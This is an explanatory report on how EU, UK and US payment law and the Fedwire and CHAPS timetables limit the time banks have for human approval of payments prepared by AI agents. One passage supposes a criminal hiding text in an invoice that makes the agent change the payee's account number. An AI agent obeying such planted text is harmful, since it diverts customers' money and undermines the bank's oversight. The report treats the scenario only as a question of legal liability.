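# Legal deadlines and payment cut-off times that limit human review of AI agents' actions in banks

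## What a blocking review is and which time limits apply to it

In a blocking review, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Banks have employees review the actions of AI agents this way. These agents are systems built on a language model that use the bank's own software to prepare or start actions such as payments, replies to customers who dispute a charge, and loan decisions. In an after-the-event check, the action takes effect at once and an employee examines it later, often as part of a sample.

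A bank does not always decide how long an employee has to approve an action. Payment law, consumer-protection law and the opening hours of the systems through which banks pay one another all set deadlines for completing actions. These deadlines can give an employee weeks or only seconds. A blocking review is impossible when only seconds are available, regardless of how many people the bank hires.

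### A payment from order to credit

Suppose a British manufacturer e-mails its bank at 14:10 on a Tuesday, asking it to send £400,000 to a supplier by wire transfer, a payment sent individually between banks rather than in a batch. The bank uses an AI agent to turn such e-mails into payments, and an employee must approve each payment.

1. Receipt. The payment order, meaning the instruction to pay a stated sum to a payee, reaches the bank.
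2. Preparation. The agent extracts the payee, account number and amount, compares them with earlier payments, and fills in the payment message.
3. Approval. The message waits until an employee has compared it with the customer's e-mail and approved, corrected or rejected it. This is the blocking review.
4. Sanctions screening. Software compares the names in the message with lists of people and firms that the bank may not pay. A possible match goes to a compliance analyst.
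5. Release. The bank sends the message to CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for high-value payments.
6. Settlement. The Bank of England moves the money from the sending bank's account to the receiving bank's account.
7. Credit. The supplier's bank adds the money to the supplier's account.

Some banks screen payments before an employee approves them, some screen them afterwards, and some do both, because the first result no longer applies if the employee corrects the payee's name. In every case, some processing remains after approval. A payment approved two minutes before the bank stops releasing payments will not go out in time if the screening software then finds a possible match.

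The step that must be completed by the legal deadline varies by jurisdiction. Under *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the payer's payment service provider (PSP, a bank or other firm that makes payments for customers) must get the money into the account of the payee's PSP (step 6) by the deadline. Britain has the same rule in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*. A European bank that releases a payment just before its deadline can therefore still be late. In the United States, the corresponding law for wire transfers is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have enacted. According to the D.C. Council's *Execution and execution date*, the District of Columbia's version of one section of Article 4A, a bank executes a payment order when it issues its own order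 to carry it out (step 5).

### Why approve first

Payments are worth checking before release because they are hard to undo. If an agent sends £400,000 to the wrong supplier and an employee notices afterwards, the money is already in someone else's account and the bank has to ask for it back. A wrong note in an internal case file, by contrast, takes a minute to correct. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator that is not specific to banks, lists payments among the irreversible actions for which an organisation should consider human approval. It also describes arrangements in which the agent works without approval and staff audit its work afterwards, and notes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

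A bank can review some agent actions before they execute and others afterwards. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a framework, SAFR, developed with eight companies including HSBC and JPMorganChase. As PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports, SAFR sorts each action an agent proposes into one of four outcomes: it executes automatically, goes ahead with a flag for review, pauses for human approval, or is denied. The pause is a blocking review, while the flag leads to a check after the action. SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, even in Singapore, but its terms are still useful for a bank in London or New York.

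General guidance on AI agents is less useful on time limits. IMDA recommends that a system deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns in its documentation against approval workflows with no timeout, because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are away. Both recommendations are sensible for an agent trying to delete a database, where a refusal does little harm. But when a customer submits a payment order, the bank already owes the customer an execution or a refusal, so an approval request left unanswered for enough hours makes the payment late.

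### Four sources of time limits

The most obvious time limits come from statute. In the EU and the UK, the general deadline for an electronic order is D+1, the end of the business day after the day of receipt. PSD2's successor will probably apply from the first half of 2028, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026), so a control that a bank builds now must first work under the present rules. The US default is shorter. Under the D.C. Council's text, the execution date is the day the bank receives the order, unless something else determines it. But a US bank generally has no duty to accept a payment order unless it has agreed to, so the contract matters more there than in Europe.

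The settlement system's timetable also limits the time for review. CHAPS and its American counterpart, the Federal Reserve's Fedwire, stop taking customers' payments in the late afternoon or early evening. A payment that misses the cut-off does not settle that day.

The contract with the customer can tighten or loosen the time limit. Banks often promise corporate customers same-day payment for orders that arrive by a stated hour, which is stricter than D+1. For some payments outside the core euro and national-currency rules, PSD2 lets the parties agree on a longer period, up to four business days if the payment stays within the Union.

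Last, the bank sets its own release cut-off, earlier than the payment system's, to leave time to repair, screen and fund payments. Reviewers probably run into this limit most often, and it is the only one of the four that the bank can change by itself.

The bank must meet the earliest limit, but comparing the four clock times alone can mislead, because a settlement system reopens the next day and a statutory deadline does not recur. Statute and contract fix the last permissible day, and the system's timetable and the bank's own cut-off fix the last hour of that day. Suppose the manufacturer's bank stops releasing CHAPS payments at 17:00. If it has promised the customer nothing beyond the statutory minimum, the £400,000 has to leave by 17:00 on Wednesday, 26 hours and 50 minutes after the e-mail arrived. The statute allows until the end of Wednesday, but the payment has to go through CHAPS,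 so the bank cannot use the hours after 17:00. If the contract promises same-day payment, the limit is 17:00 on Tuesday, and the bank has 2 hours and 50 minutes for preparation, approval and screening together.

The consequences of missing a time limit depend on where the limit comes from. A payment that misses the bank's own cut-off may still go out if someone in the treasury department agrees to an exception. A payment that misses the payment system's closing time waits until the next business day, and whether that delay matters depends on the contract and the statute. Under PSD2, a payment service provider that executes a payment late is liable to its customer for any charges the provider is responsible for and any interest the customer has to pay as a result.

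"Cut-off" has two meanings here. A release cut-off, like the 17:00 above, reduces the time available for review. A receipt cut-off adds time, because the bank may treat an order that arrives after it as received on the next business day. British law allows a receipt cut-off only "towards the end of a business day" (Better Regulation, *Regulation 81 Receipt of payment orders*), so a British bank would struggle to justify one at noon. New York law is looser. It lets a bank set different cut-offs for different categories of payment orders (New York State Senate, *Time Payment Order is Received*), and the bank may treat an order that arrives after its cut-off as received when the next funds-transfer business day opens (FindLaw's copy of the same section). A New York bank could plausibly put orders that need a blocking review into a category with an earlier cut-off.

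### Whose order starts the time

Under PSD2, the time limit for a customer's payment starts at the "time of receipt", which is when the payer's bank receives the order. The time the bank then takes to prepare the payment doesn't change this starting point. If the agent needs 40 minutes because the customer database is slow, the reviewer has 40 minutes less. A dashboard that counts from when a case enters the approval queue will therefore overstate the time left.

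An order with a future date gives the reviewer more time. When the customer and bank agree that execution will start on a particular day, PSD2 treats that day as the time of receipt. If a company sends its payroll on Monday for payment on Thursday, the bank has three days for the agent to prepare the payments and an employee to approve them before the statutory period begins.

The execution times in EU and UK payment law do not cover payments between PSPs for their own account. For example, without any customer order, an agent in the treasury department might propose moving £50 million to another bank to cover an expected outflow. The only time limits are then the settlement system's timetable and whatever the bank has promised its counterparty. The bank can also have the agent start at nine in the morning, whereas an agent acting on a customer's e-mail that arrives at 14:10 cannot start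 before then.

This is usually true, but it depends on whether someone outside the bank is already entitled to the result. For example, the bank starts a refund itself, yet may owe it to a customer by law. PSD2 requires the payer's PSP to return the money without undue delay when it is liable for a failed payment.

The time limits for disputes and credit applications also start with the customer's action. In the United States, under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, time runs from the customer's notice of an error. Under Regulation B, which covers credit applications, it runs from the completed application.

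| Action | What starts the time or sets its end | Main source of the limit | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | Receipt of the order | Statute in the EU, system rules in the UK and US | Seconds (ten in the EU) |
| ACH batch (Automated Clearing House, the US network that exchanges payments in batches) | The deadline of the next batch | System timetable | Hours |
| Fedwire or CHAPS payment on the same day | The system's close | System timetable and contract | Hours |
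| Ordinary EU or UK transfer | Receipt of the order | Statute | One business day after the day of receipt |
| Disputed electronic transfer, US consumer | The customer's notice | Regulation E | About two weeks, longer if the bank credits the customer provisionally |
| Credit application, US | The completed application | Regulation B | About a month |

More than one row can apply to the same payment. The manufacturer's £400,000 payment has a statutory deadline because it is a UK transfer and a closing time because it goes through CHAPS, so the calculation above had to include both.

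Suppose an employee needs four minutes to check one item properly. For a disputed transaction, that is negligible, and the main risk is the backlog of cases already waiting for a reviewer. For CHAPS payments at 16:50, there may be time to check one case but not five. For an instant payment in the EU, four minutes is 24 times the period allowed, so people can exercise judgement only before the order arrives, by setting limits on what the agent may do, and after the money has gone.

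### What banks now hand to agents

In the best-described uses, agents do not release money. At the US bank BNY, an agent can read a client's e-mail about a transfer that has not settled, pull the records and draft a reply, and a manager reviews the draft before it goes out. This is a blocking review of an outgoing message about a payment. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) takes this account from a Microsoft case study and reports that BNY's open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Microsoft sells AI systems to businesses, so its account should be read with some caution. In Singapore, DBS, OCBC and UOB are redesigning customer onboarding, identity checks, compliance and operations around agents, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*.

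The use of agents for payments is at an earlier stage. SAFR covers agents that initiate payments or approve credit applications (Fintech News Singapore), but the existence of a framework doesn't show that many banks run such agents. Practitioners sound wary. At a 2026 panel hosted by Nacha, which writes the rules for ACH, the consultant Jagdeep Sahota said he would hold back for now on a model "independently deciding to move money" (Nacha, *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models*, 2026). Cécile De Sousa, chief operating officer for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, told The Banker that she found it hard to imagine relying completely on agents for payments, or even supervising a large number of them (interview relayed by TechRound).

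Customers' own agents are being introduced faster. In March 2026, Mastercard and Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent inside a regulated bank, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, describes pre-funded wallets from which an agent can spend up to a cap without approval of each transaction. The customer makes the human decision in advance by setting the cap.

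Suppliers of payment technology expect banks and businesses to go the same way. In PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, executives of firms such as Paymentology and i2c predict that software will take over routine approvals, while staff will still handle unusual amounts, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information. These executives have products to sell, but the pressure to cut costs is real. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's AI customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for language model usage charges. The finding covers a single workflow that doesn't move money. If human oversight made up a similar share of a bank's costs for payments,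 the bank would have a reason to apply blocking reviews to fewer of them, even where the deadline leaves plenty of time for review.

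## Next-business-day execution in EU and UK law

For most transfers, the D+1 deadline gives reviewers at a European or British bank hours, and sometimes a whole working day. The law lets a bank go past D+1 in a few situations, mainly suspected fraud and suspected money laundering, but not because it is short of reviewers.

### Counting the days from a Friday afternoon

Suppose a bank has a receipt cut-off of 17:00 and there are no public holidays. If a customer's order arrives on Friday at 16:50, Friday is the day of receipt, so the money must be in the account of the payee's bank by the end of Monday. If the order arrives at 17:10, PSD2 lets the bank treat it as received on Monday, which moves the deadline to the end of Tuesday. An order that arrives on Saturday also counts as received on Monday if the bank does not do business at weekends. Regulation 81 of the British rules works the same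 way.

| Order arrives | Day of receipt in law | Electronic order due by the end of | Paper order due by the end of | Longest UK delay for suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:50 | Friday | Monday | Tuesday | End of Thursday |
| Friday 17:10 | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | End of the next Friday |
| Saturday 11:00 | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | End of the next Friday |

The two Friday orders arrive twenty minutes apart, but the bank has one more business day to execute the later one. A review queue that shows only waiting times does not show this difference, so the software should store the legal day of receipt with every case. The 16:50 order counts as received on Friday even if the agent opens the e-mail at 17:15.

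Article 52 of PSD2 requires a bank to tell customers about the cut-off before they sign the framework contract, the standing agreement that governs payments from an account. A bank whose contract gives 17:00 therefore cannot move the cut-off to 15:30 on a busy day to help its reviewers.

Where the table gives the end of a day, a CHAPS payment still has to leave by the bank's release cut-off.

### Payments and currencies

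Under PSD2, a bank and its customer cannot agree to extend the D+1 deadline for payments in euro, or for domestic payments in the currency of a member state outside the euro area, such as zloty payments within Poland. They also cannot extend it for payments with a single conversion between the euro and one of those currencies, if the conversion takes place in the non-euro country and any cross-border transfer is made in euro.

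For other payments within the scope of these rules, D+1 is only the default. A company in Stockholm that sends Swedish kronor to a supplier in Berlin can agree with its bank on a period of up to four business days. Article 2 of PSD2 excludes payments in non-EU currencies, such as dollars, from the execution-time rules, so for those the bank has to check its contract and the timetable of the system that carries the payment.

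Sterling payments within the UK have a deadline of the end of the next business day after receipt (D+1). The Payment Services Regulations 2017 extend this to the end of the fourth business day for payments within the UK that fall outside the core categories.

In both the EU and the UK, payment orders that the customer places on paper get one more business day. A bank that scans a signed form for an agent to read should therefore still have the extra day. An e-mail with a PDF attached is an electronic order, so it does not qualify. PSD2 allows member states to set shorter times for domestic payments, so a bank that runs one review process for several countries needs to check each country's law.

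Article 61 of PSD2 lets a bank and a business customer contract out of several provisions, including the one on liability for late execution, but not the D+1 deadline. A clause giving the bank three business days to review euro payments prepared by its AI agent would therefore not override that deadline, even if the customer were a multinational with its own lawyers.

A bank and its customer can still agree on a later start date, as with the payroll sent on Monday for payment on Thursday. A standard term under which execution of every order begins two days after arrival would be hard to reconcile with a deadline that the parties cannot otherwise extend, and a bank should get legal advice before relying on one.

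### Refusing an order

The D+1 deadline does not apply to an order that the bank refuses, because PSD2 treats a refused order as never received for the purposes of the time limit and of liability for non-execution. But the bank must carry out an authorised order that meets all the conditions in the payer's framework contract, unless other law forbids this. Typical conditions are that the account holds enough money and that the order includes a valid account number. A bank could try to add approval by an employee as a condition, but meeting it would depend entirely on the bank, which would leave the duty to execute with very little effect.

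The bank must notify the customer of a refusal at the earliest opportunity, and no later than the deadline for executing the payment. For the 16:50 order, that deadline is the end of Monday. The notice must give the reasons, if possible, and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. The framework contract may allow a reasonable fee for a refusal if the refusal is objectively justified. Regulation 82 contains the UK rules on refusal.

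Once the bank has received an order for immediate execution, the customer can no longer withdraw it alone, but the two can agree to cancel it. If a reviewer calls the customer about an odd invoice and its finance director asks the bank to cancel the payment, the bank can agree and no longer has to meet the execution deadline.

### What a late payment costs

PSD2 makes the payer's bank liable to the payer for correct execution unless it can prove that the payee's bank received the money on time. When a payment arrives late, the payer's bank can ask the payee's bank to date the credit as if the payment had arrived on time, so the payee loses no interest on the money. The payer's bank also owes its customer any charges and interest that the delay caused.

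These sums are often small. If the manufacturer's supplier charges 8% a year on overdue invoices, one day's delay on £400,000 costs about £88. If the agent had instead copied the account number wrongly and nobody had noticed, the bank could owe the manufacturer the whole £400,000. PSD2 protects a bank that follows a wrong account number supplied by its customer, but not if the bank's own software introduced the error. For a reviewer with little time, comparing the account number with the customer's message is probably the most valuable check.

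On these figures, being a day late would save the bank money on average whenever the chance of an undetected and unrecoverable error was above roughly 1 in 4,600. But D+1 is a legal duty, and the bank can't lawfully choose to breach it by paying the £88 in interest. The customer's loss can also be far larger than the interest, for example if a late payment causes a property purchase to collapse, and PSD2 leaves further compensation to the contract and to national law.

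PSD2 excuses a bank for being late because of abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, if it could not have avoided the consequences despite all efforts. A flood that closes the review centre and its backup site might qualify. A long review queue on a Friday afternoon would not, because the bank can predict busy hours from its own records and decides how many reviewers to employ.

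### The British extension for suspected fraud

Since 30 October 2024, British law has let banks hold some payments past D+1 to reduce authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. According to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from Britain's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, a bank may delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone else's fraud or dishonesty led the payer to place it. The bank must establish those grounds by D+1.

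For the order that arrived on Friday at 16:50, the steps are as follows.

1. By the end of Monday, the bank must have its grounds for suspicion. If it does not, it loses the right to the extension.
2. Also by the end of Monday, and sooner if possible, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and anything the customer needs to provide or do.
3. By the end of Thursday at the latest, it must either get the money to the payee's bank or refuse the order and notify the customer.

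The extension covers only payments in sterling within the UK that the payer has authorised. It excludes payments initiated by or through the payee, including card payments of this kind. A business customer larger than a micro-enterprise can agree with its bank that the extension will not apply, but a charity cannot. Before a bank designs a hold for corporate payments, it should check whether its contracts exclude the extension.

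"Reasonable grounds" must have an objective basis in fact and go beyond speculation, but the bank does not have to know that a fraud took place. The FCA stresses that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, since customers with steady habits sometimes act out of character and many others have good reasons for erratic account activity. A first payment of £400,000 to a new supplier is unusual and may deserve a question. If the supplier's bank details also came from an e-mail address that differs by one letter from the usual one, the bank has a fact that points to fraud.

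The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors. Some respondents wanted to keep the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments. Others objected that firms would feel pushed to delay a payment whenever a listed factor appeared, and the FCA dropped it. A bank therefore has no official checklist to program into an agent. It can use the output of its fraud-detection software as part of the assessment, but the FCA expects it to calibrate that software to minimise the impact on legitimate payments.

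Even with good grounds, the bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or relevant third parties, such as the police or the payee's bank, and find out whether it should execute the order. Once the bank has established that the payment should go ahead, it must send the money. In the FCA's view, a policy of always waiting until the fourth day would breach this rule. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and keeps earning any interest due, but the payer cannot spend it.

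Regulation 94A makes the bank liable for interest and charges that the customer incurs as a direct result of the delay, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. These include charges from third parties, so if the bank holds a transfer to a credit card account and the card company adds a late fee, the bank has to cover the fee. The regulation does not require the bank to compensate the customer for an investment opportunity missed because of the delay.

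The notice should normally explain the risk clearly enough for the customer to understand. The bank must leave out this explanation where giving it would be unlawful, and it should not notify a customer it now suspects of taking part in the fraud. An AI agent could draft the notice, but the FCA thinks a bank will probably need people the customer can reach in real time, by telephone or in a branch, for the conversation that follows.

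### Reviewer shortages and blanket approval rules

If 60 of Friday's orders are still waiting for approval at 16:30 on Monday, the bank cannot use the British extension to clear them on Tuesday. It has no reason to suspect that anyone deceived these 60 customers, and it is not using the delay to contact them or investigate a fraud.

A rule that an employee must approve every payment the agent prepares fails for the same reason. The agent prepares payments because of how the bank works, so its involvement is not evidence that a criminal misled the customer. The bank could make the rule look more like an investigation by having reviewers telephone every customer, but this would satisfy only the condition about the purpose of the delay, not the condition about suspicion.

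A bank with too few reviewers can also lose extensions it would otherwise have had. If one of the 60 orders is the result of fraud and no one looks at it until Tuesday, the time for establishing grounds to suspect fraud has passed. The bank can avoid this by screening the whole queue for signs of fraud early on Monday, before anyone starts the slower comparison of invoices and account numbers. Software can do this screening, as long as its output gives the bank facts to support a suspicion and a person can take up the flagged cases the same day.

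Errors by the agent are harder to classify. If the agent misreads an invoice and enters the wrong amount, there is no fraud, so the bank gets no extension and has to correct the payment and send it on time.

Suppose a criminal hides text in an invoice that causes the agent to change the supplier's account number. An outsider has committed fraud, but the manufacturer's order was genuine and correct, and the criminal interfered with it only inside the bank. The bank probably still has to execute the genuine order by D+1. It may have good reason to investigate how the text got through, but it can do that without holding the customer's money.

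The extension does not apply either if a criminal sends the order from the manufacturer's hacked mailbox, because it covers only payments that the payer authorised. The bank should not pay at all, since its customer never gave the instruction.

A review screen with a single button marked "suspicious" would mix these cases up. Reviewers need to record whom they suspect and of what, because that determines how long the bank may wait and whether it may tell the customer. The FCA also expects banks to record the grounds for suspicion, the length of each delay and whether the payment went through. A manager could use those records to check whether reviewers are using the fraud extension to work through an ordinary backlog.

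### When money-laundering law forbids the payment

When a bank suspects that money comes from crime, it has to follow the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which makes dealing with criminal property an offence. Suppose a fraud victim's £400,000 has already arrived in an account that the fraudster controls, and the fraudster orders the bank to send it abroad. The bank cannot use the four-day extension, because the suspected fraudster is the payer.

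The bank can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which protects it from prosecution if it goes ahead with the transaction. The Act gives the agency seven working days to refuse. If the agency refuses within that time, the bank cannot safely proceed for a further 31 days. A lawful hold can therefore last well beyond D+1, and beyond the fourth business day.

PSD2 exempts a bank from liability for late or failed execution where other legal obligations bind it, and regulation 96(2) does the same in the UK. This exemption does not cover every hold. The FCA treats delaying a payment for suspected fraud and reporting suspected money laundering as separate assessments, so grounds for one are not automatically grounds for the other.

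Regulation 96(2) matters most for incoming money. The payee's bank normally has to make funds available immediately after receiving them, so it cannot have an employee approve every credit that an agent has examined. The FCA considers that the bank is not liable for holding incoming funds if releasing them would breach the laws against money laundering or terrorist financing. The FCA takes the same view if the bank's nominated officer (the person who decides on suspicions of money laundering) cannot yet determine, for reasons outside the bank's control, whether releasing the funds would break those laws.

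The words "outside its control" exclude most staffing problems. The officer may need information from the payee, the payer's bank or the police, and the bank cannot force any of them to answer quickly. But if the officer has all the information and the delay comes from 200 other alerts waiting to be read first, the cause is within the bank's control. The FCA expects the bank to reach its conclusion as quickly as practicable and to release the money as soon as it finds that nothing prevents it. The bank should then date the credit from the time the funds arrived.

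### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The EU has no equivalent of Britain's four-day extension. PSD2's own four-day limit applies to longer execution periods that customers agree to, not to ordinary euro transfers. The Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2, deals with suspected fraud directly but allows less time.

The negotiators' compromise text of 17 April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the current rules on when a payment order is received, the cut-off near the end of the day, execution by the end of the next business day (D+1) and the extra day for paper orders. It raises the maximum from four business days to five where the parties may agree on a longer period for a payment within the Union.

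The larger change will require a bank to monitor each payment for fraud before executing it. The monitoring must draw on the customer's earlier payments and consider, among other things, the amount, known fraud methods and signs of malware. If the bank skips this step and the payer suffers a loss, the bank is liable. It will also have to refund the payer if it cannot show that both banks did their monitoring. The text does not require a person to do any of the monitoring, so a bank could comply with software that examines every payment and sends only some to reviewers.

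An EU bank must suspend a payment when the monitoring or other information gives it objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, whereas the British extension only allows a bank to delay. If an EU bank has such reasons and lets the payment go, the payer will bear no loss unless the payer was part of the fraud, and the bank must prove that it followed the rule. As in Britain, an unusual payment does not by itself justify suspicion. Nor does a mismatch between the payee's name and the account number.

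After suspending a payment, the bank must make all reasonable efforts to contact the payer by D+1, and it must give the payer a way to reach it at any time. If the payer does not answer by then, the bank has to decide using the information it has. If it refuses the payment, it must also give notice by D+1. The notice must give specific reasons and go to both the payer and the payee's bank, unless other law prohibits this. The bank may not charge a fee for refusing a payment that it suspects is fraudulent.

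The compromise text does not make entirely clear whether a suspended payment may still go out after D+1. The duty to suspend applies "notwithstanding" the D+1 deadline, which suggests that suspending a payment would not in itself breach that deadline. But the text provides no extra days for investigation, and the steps that follow a suspension refer back to D+1. A cautious bank would therefore plan to decide by then. For the Friday 16:50 order, it would have until the end of Monday, while a British bank with the same suspicion could have until Thursday.

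This will probably make reviewers busier. A bank that suspends too few payments risks paying for the frauds it missed, but if it suspends too many, its staff have to contact all the affected customers within about a business day. Neither the suspension rule nor the monitoring rule helps a bank that wants more time to approve what its AI agents prepare, because it can suspend a payment only if it has reasons to suspect fraud in that transaction.

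The payee's bank will be able to return a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to think the payment is fraudulent, and it must do so if those reasons are clear and incontrovertible. For an ordinary transfer, the money has to be back with the payer's bank within the original D+1 period. Someone reviewing the work of an agent that examines incoming payments would therefore have even less time than someone reviewing an agent that prepares outgoing ones, because part of the period will have passed before the money arrives.

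The regulation is close to adoption. *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (Council of the EU, 2026), a note from May, describes the package as an early second-reading agreement, in which Parliament and the Council settle the wording before the Council adopts its position. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026, and *EU PSD3/PSR* (Legal 500, 2026) confirms that Parliament had yet to adopt the regulation on 19 November. *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (The Paypers, 2026) gives 14 December as the indicative date for the plenary vote and notes that Parliament can still reject or amend the text by an absolute majority of its members. Either looks unlikely, since Parliament's economic affairs committee backed the regulation by 45 votes to two.

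The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication in the EU's Official Journal, and most of it applies 21 months later. The Paypers calculates that if it is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud rules will apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Clifford Chance had expected them to apply in the first half of 2028. The extension of the name check to all credit transfers, and liability for errors in that check, apply six months after the rest.

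Britain also plans to replace its rules. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lists the Payment Services Regulations 2017 among the EU-derived laws to be revoked when the Treasury decides, and the FCA is expected to move much of their content into its own rulebook. Revocation alone does not change any deadline, but a bank should store D+1 and the four-day limit as settings it can change without rebuilding the review process.

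## Fedwire and CHAPS cut-off times for high-value payments

People who choose Fedwire or CHAPS usually need the money to arrive the same day, so a bank can meet the D+1 deadline and still pay too late for its customer. For these payments, how long a reviewer has depends mainly on when each system stops taking customers' payments.

### The two timetables

| | Fedwire (Eastern Time) | CHAPS (London time) |
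|---|---|---|
| Opening | 9:00 p.m. on the previous calendar day | 06:00 |
| Cut-off for tax payments to the US Treasury | 5:00 p.m. | Not applicable |
| Cut-off for customer payments | 6:45 p.m. | 17:40 |
| Cut-off for payments between banks | 7:00 p.m. | 18:00 |
| Latest close after an extension | Varies | 20:00 |

The Fedwire times come from the Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service Operating Hours*. Fedwire's business day for Monday begins at 9:00 p.m. on Sunday. Saturdays, Sundays and Federal Reserve holidays are not business days.

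If an AI agent prepares a supplier payment and a federal tax payment for the same company at 4:30 p.m., the bank has 2 hours and 15 minutes to review and send the supplier payment but only 30 minutes for the tax payment. If the bank reviews payments in order of arrival, the tax payment could easily end up behind a dozen supplier payments with later cut-offs.

Fedwire's cut-off includes the whole of the stated minute, so a customer transfer is on time if it arrives by 6:45:59 p.m. The deadline applies to when the message reaches Fedwire, not when the reviewer approves it.

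Fedwire rejects a customer transfer that arrives at 6:50 p.m. unless the Reserve Banks have extended the cut-off. The sending bank can queue the payment for the next business day only after Fedwire closes at 7:00 p.m., so its own software has to hold the payment for ten minutes and then resend it. On a Tuesday, the queued payment goes through when Fedwire reopens at 9:00 p.m. It is only about two hours late, but it belongs to Wednesday's business day, so the bank has broken any promise to its customer to pay on Tuesday.

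A payment that misses Friday's cut-off has to wait until 9:00 p.m. on Sunday, or on Monday if Monday is a holiday. Banks that connect through FedLine Direct can queue messages until 11:30 p.m. on Friday. Those that use FedLine Advantage must stop at 7:15 p.m. and cannot resume until 7:45 p.m. on the evening Fedwire reopens. At a bank with FedLine Advantage, a reviewer who works until 8:00 p.m. on Friday can still approve payments after 7:15 p.m., but the bank has to store them itself over the weekend.

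The Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* and *Summary of RTGS daily timetable* both give 17:40 as the cut-off for customer payments. Only payments between financial institutions may settle in the twenty minutes between then and the close. If a reviewer approves the manufacturer's £400,000 payment at 17:45, the bank can't send it until the next morning, even though CHAPS is still open.

The manual also requires each direct participant (a bank with its own connection to CHAPS) to send by 17:40 all the customer payments it has accepted for that day. A bank that confirms same-day payment before anyone has reviewed the order therefore risks breaking this rule as well as its promise to the customer. The bank would probably be safer acknowledging the order at once and confirming the payment date only after approval.

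### Asking for an extension

Both systems sometimes stay open late, but a shortage of reviewers is unlikely to justify an extension. Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *Wholesale Services Extension Guidelines*, the Reserve Banks may extend a Fedwire cut-off if their own network equipment fails, or if a significant operating problem at a bank or major dealer would leave more than $3 billion of transfers unprocessed that day. The threshold was $1 billion in an older edition, the *Extension Guidelines*.

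The average Fedwire payment in 2024 was worth $5.4 million and the median about $18,000, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025). A bank would need about 560 unsent payments of average size, or more than 160,000 of median size, to pass the $3 billion threshold, so a backlog of 60 ordinary customer payments would fall well short of it. The bank also needs to request an extension at least 15 minutes before the cut-off, because the Reserve Banks may turn down a later request. For customer transfers, this means someone has to notice the problem by 6:30 p.m.

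CHAPS has no minimum amount. A direct participant may request an extension if it cannot send all the payments it has accepted from customers for that day. Read literally, this could include payments held in a review queue. The Bank of England may not unreasonably withhold approval. But under the manual, participants should design their processes so that they seldom need an extension. A bank that regularly requested extensions because its reviewers were behind would have trouble showing that it had done this.

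Participants can request an extension for customer payments only until 17:30, ten minutes before CHAPS stops accepting those payments. A team leader who finds twelve unapproved payments at 17:35 therefore cannot request one. The bank must also warn the Bank of England as soon as it has reasonable grounds to believe that it will not send all its accepted payments. It would therefore help to forecast by mid-afternoon how many cases the reviewers will finish by 17:40, while the bank can still move people to the queue.

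### CHAPS targets during the day

British banks cannot leave all their CHAPS payments until just before the cut-off. The manual says direct participants should settle payments as soon as reasonably practicable, and it sets targets for two of its four categories of participant. Banks in those two categories must settle 50% of their payments by value by 12:00, 75% by 15:00 and 90% by 17:00. The Bank of England averages the figures over each calendar month and excludes some payments, such as those a bank makes to its own account.

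The targets matter much more for a bank's own large transfers than for its customers' payments. Suppose a bank sends £10 billion a day and normally settles 52% of it by noon. Holding a hundred customer payments of £400,000 until the afternoon would lower that share by only 0.4 percentage points, while holding twenty £50 million payments that an agent in its treasury department had proposed would lower it by ten points, to 42%.

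If this happened every day for a month, the bank would be in what the manual calls a presumptive breach, which applies below 48% for one category and below 44% for the other. The Bank of England would then consider the cause and likely impact before deciding whether to treat it as a breach. A bank that wants people to approve its treasury agent's proposals should have most of those reviewers at work in the morning, even though no customer is waiting for these payments.

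Under the manual, the duty to settle promptly is "subject to passing its relevant internal verification checking", which seems to cover a blocking review. The percentage targets have no such exception, but a bank can apply for a temporary waiver if circumstances outside its control, including aspects of its business model, prevent it from meeting them. It should apply at least three months ahead and has to supply a year of payment data. A review policy that the bank adopted voluntarily would be a weak basis for a waiver.

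### Banks' own cut-offs for customers

Customers usually have to submit their payments well before the settlement system's cut-off. Starling, a British app-based bank, tells its customers to send CHAPS payments between 9:00 and 15:00 on working days for same-day payment (Starling Bank's *What is CHAPS*). The 15:00 deadline is 2 hours and 40 minutes before CHAPS stops taking customer payments.

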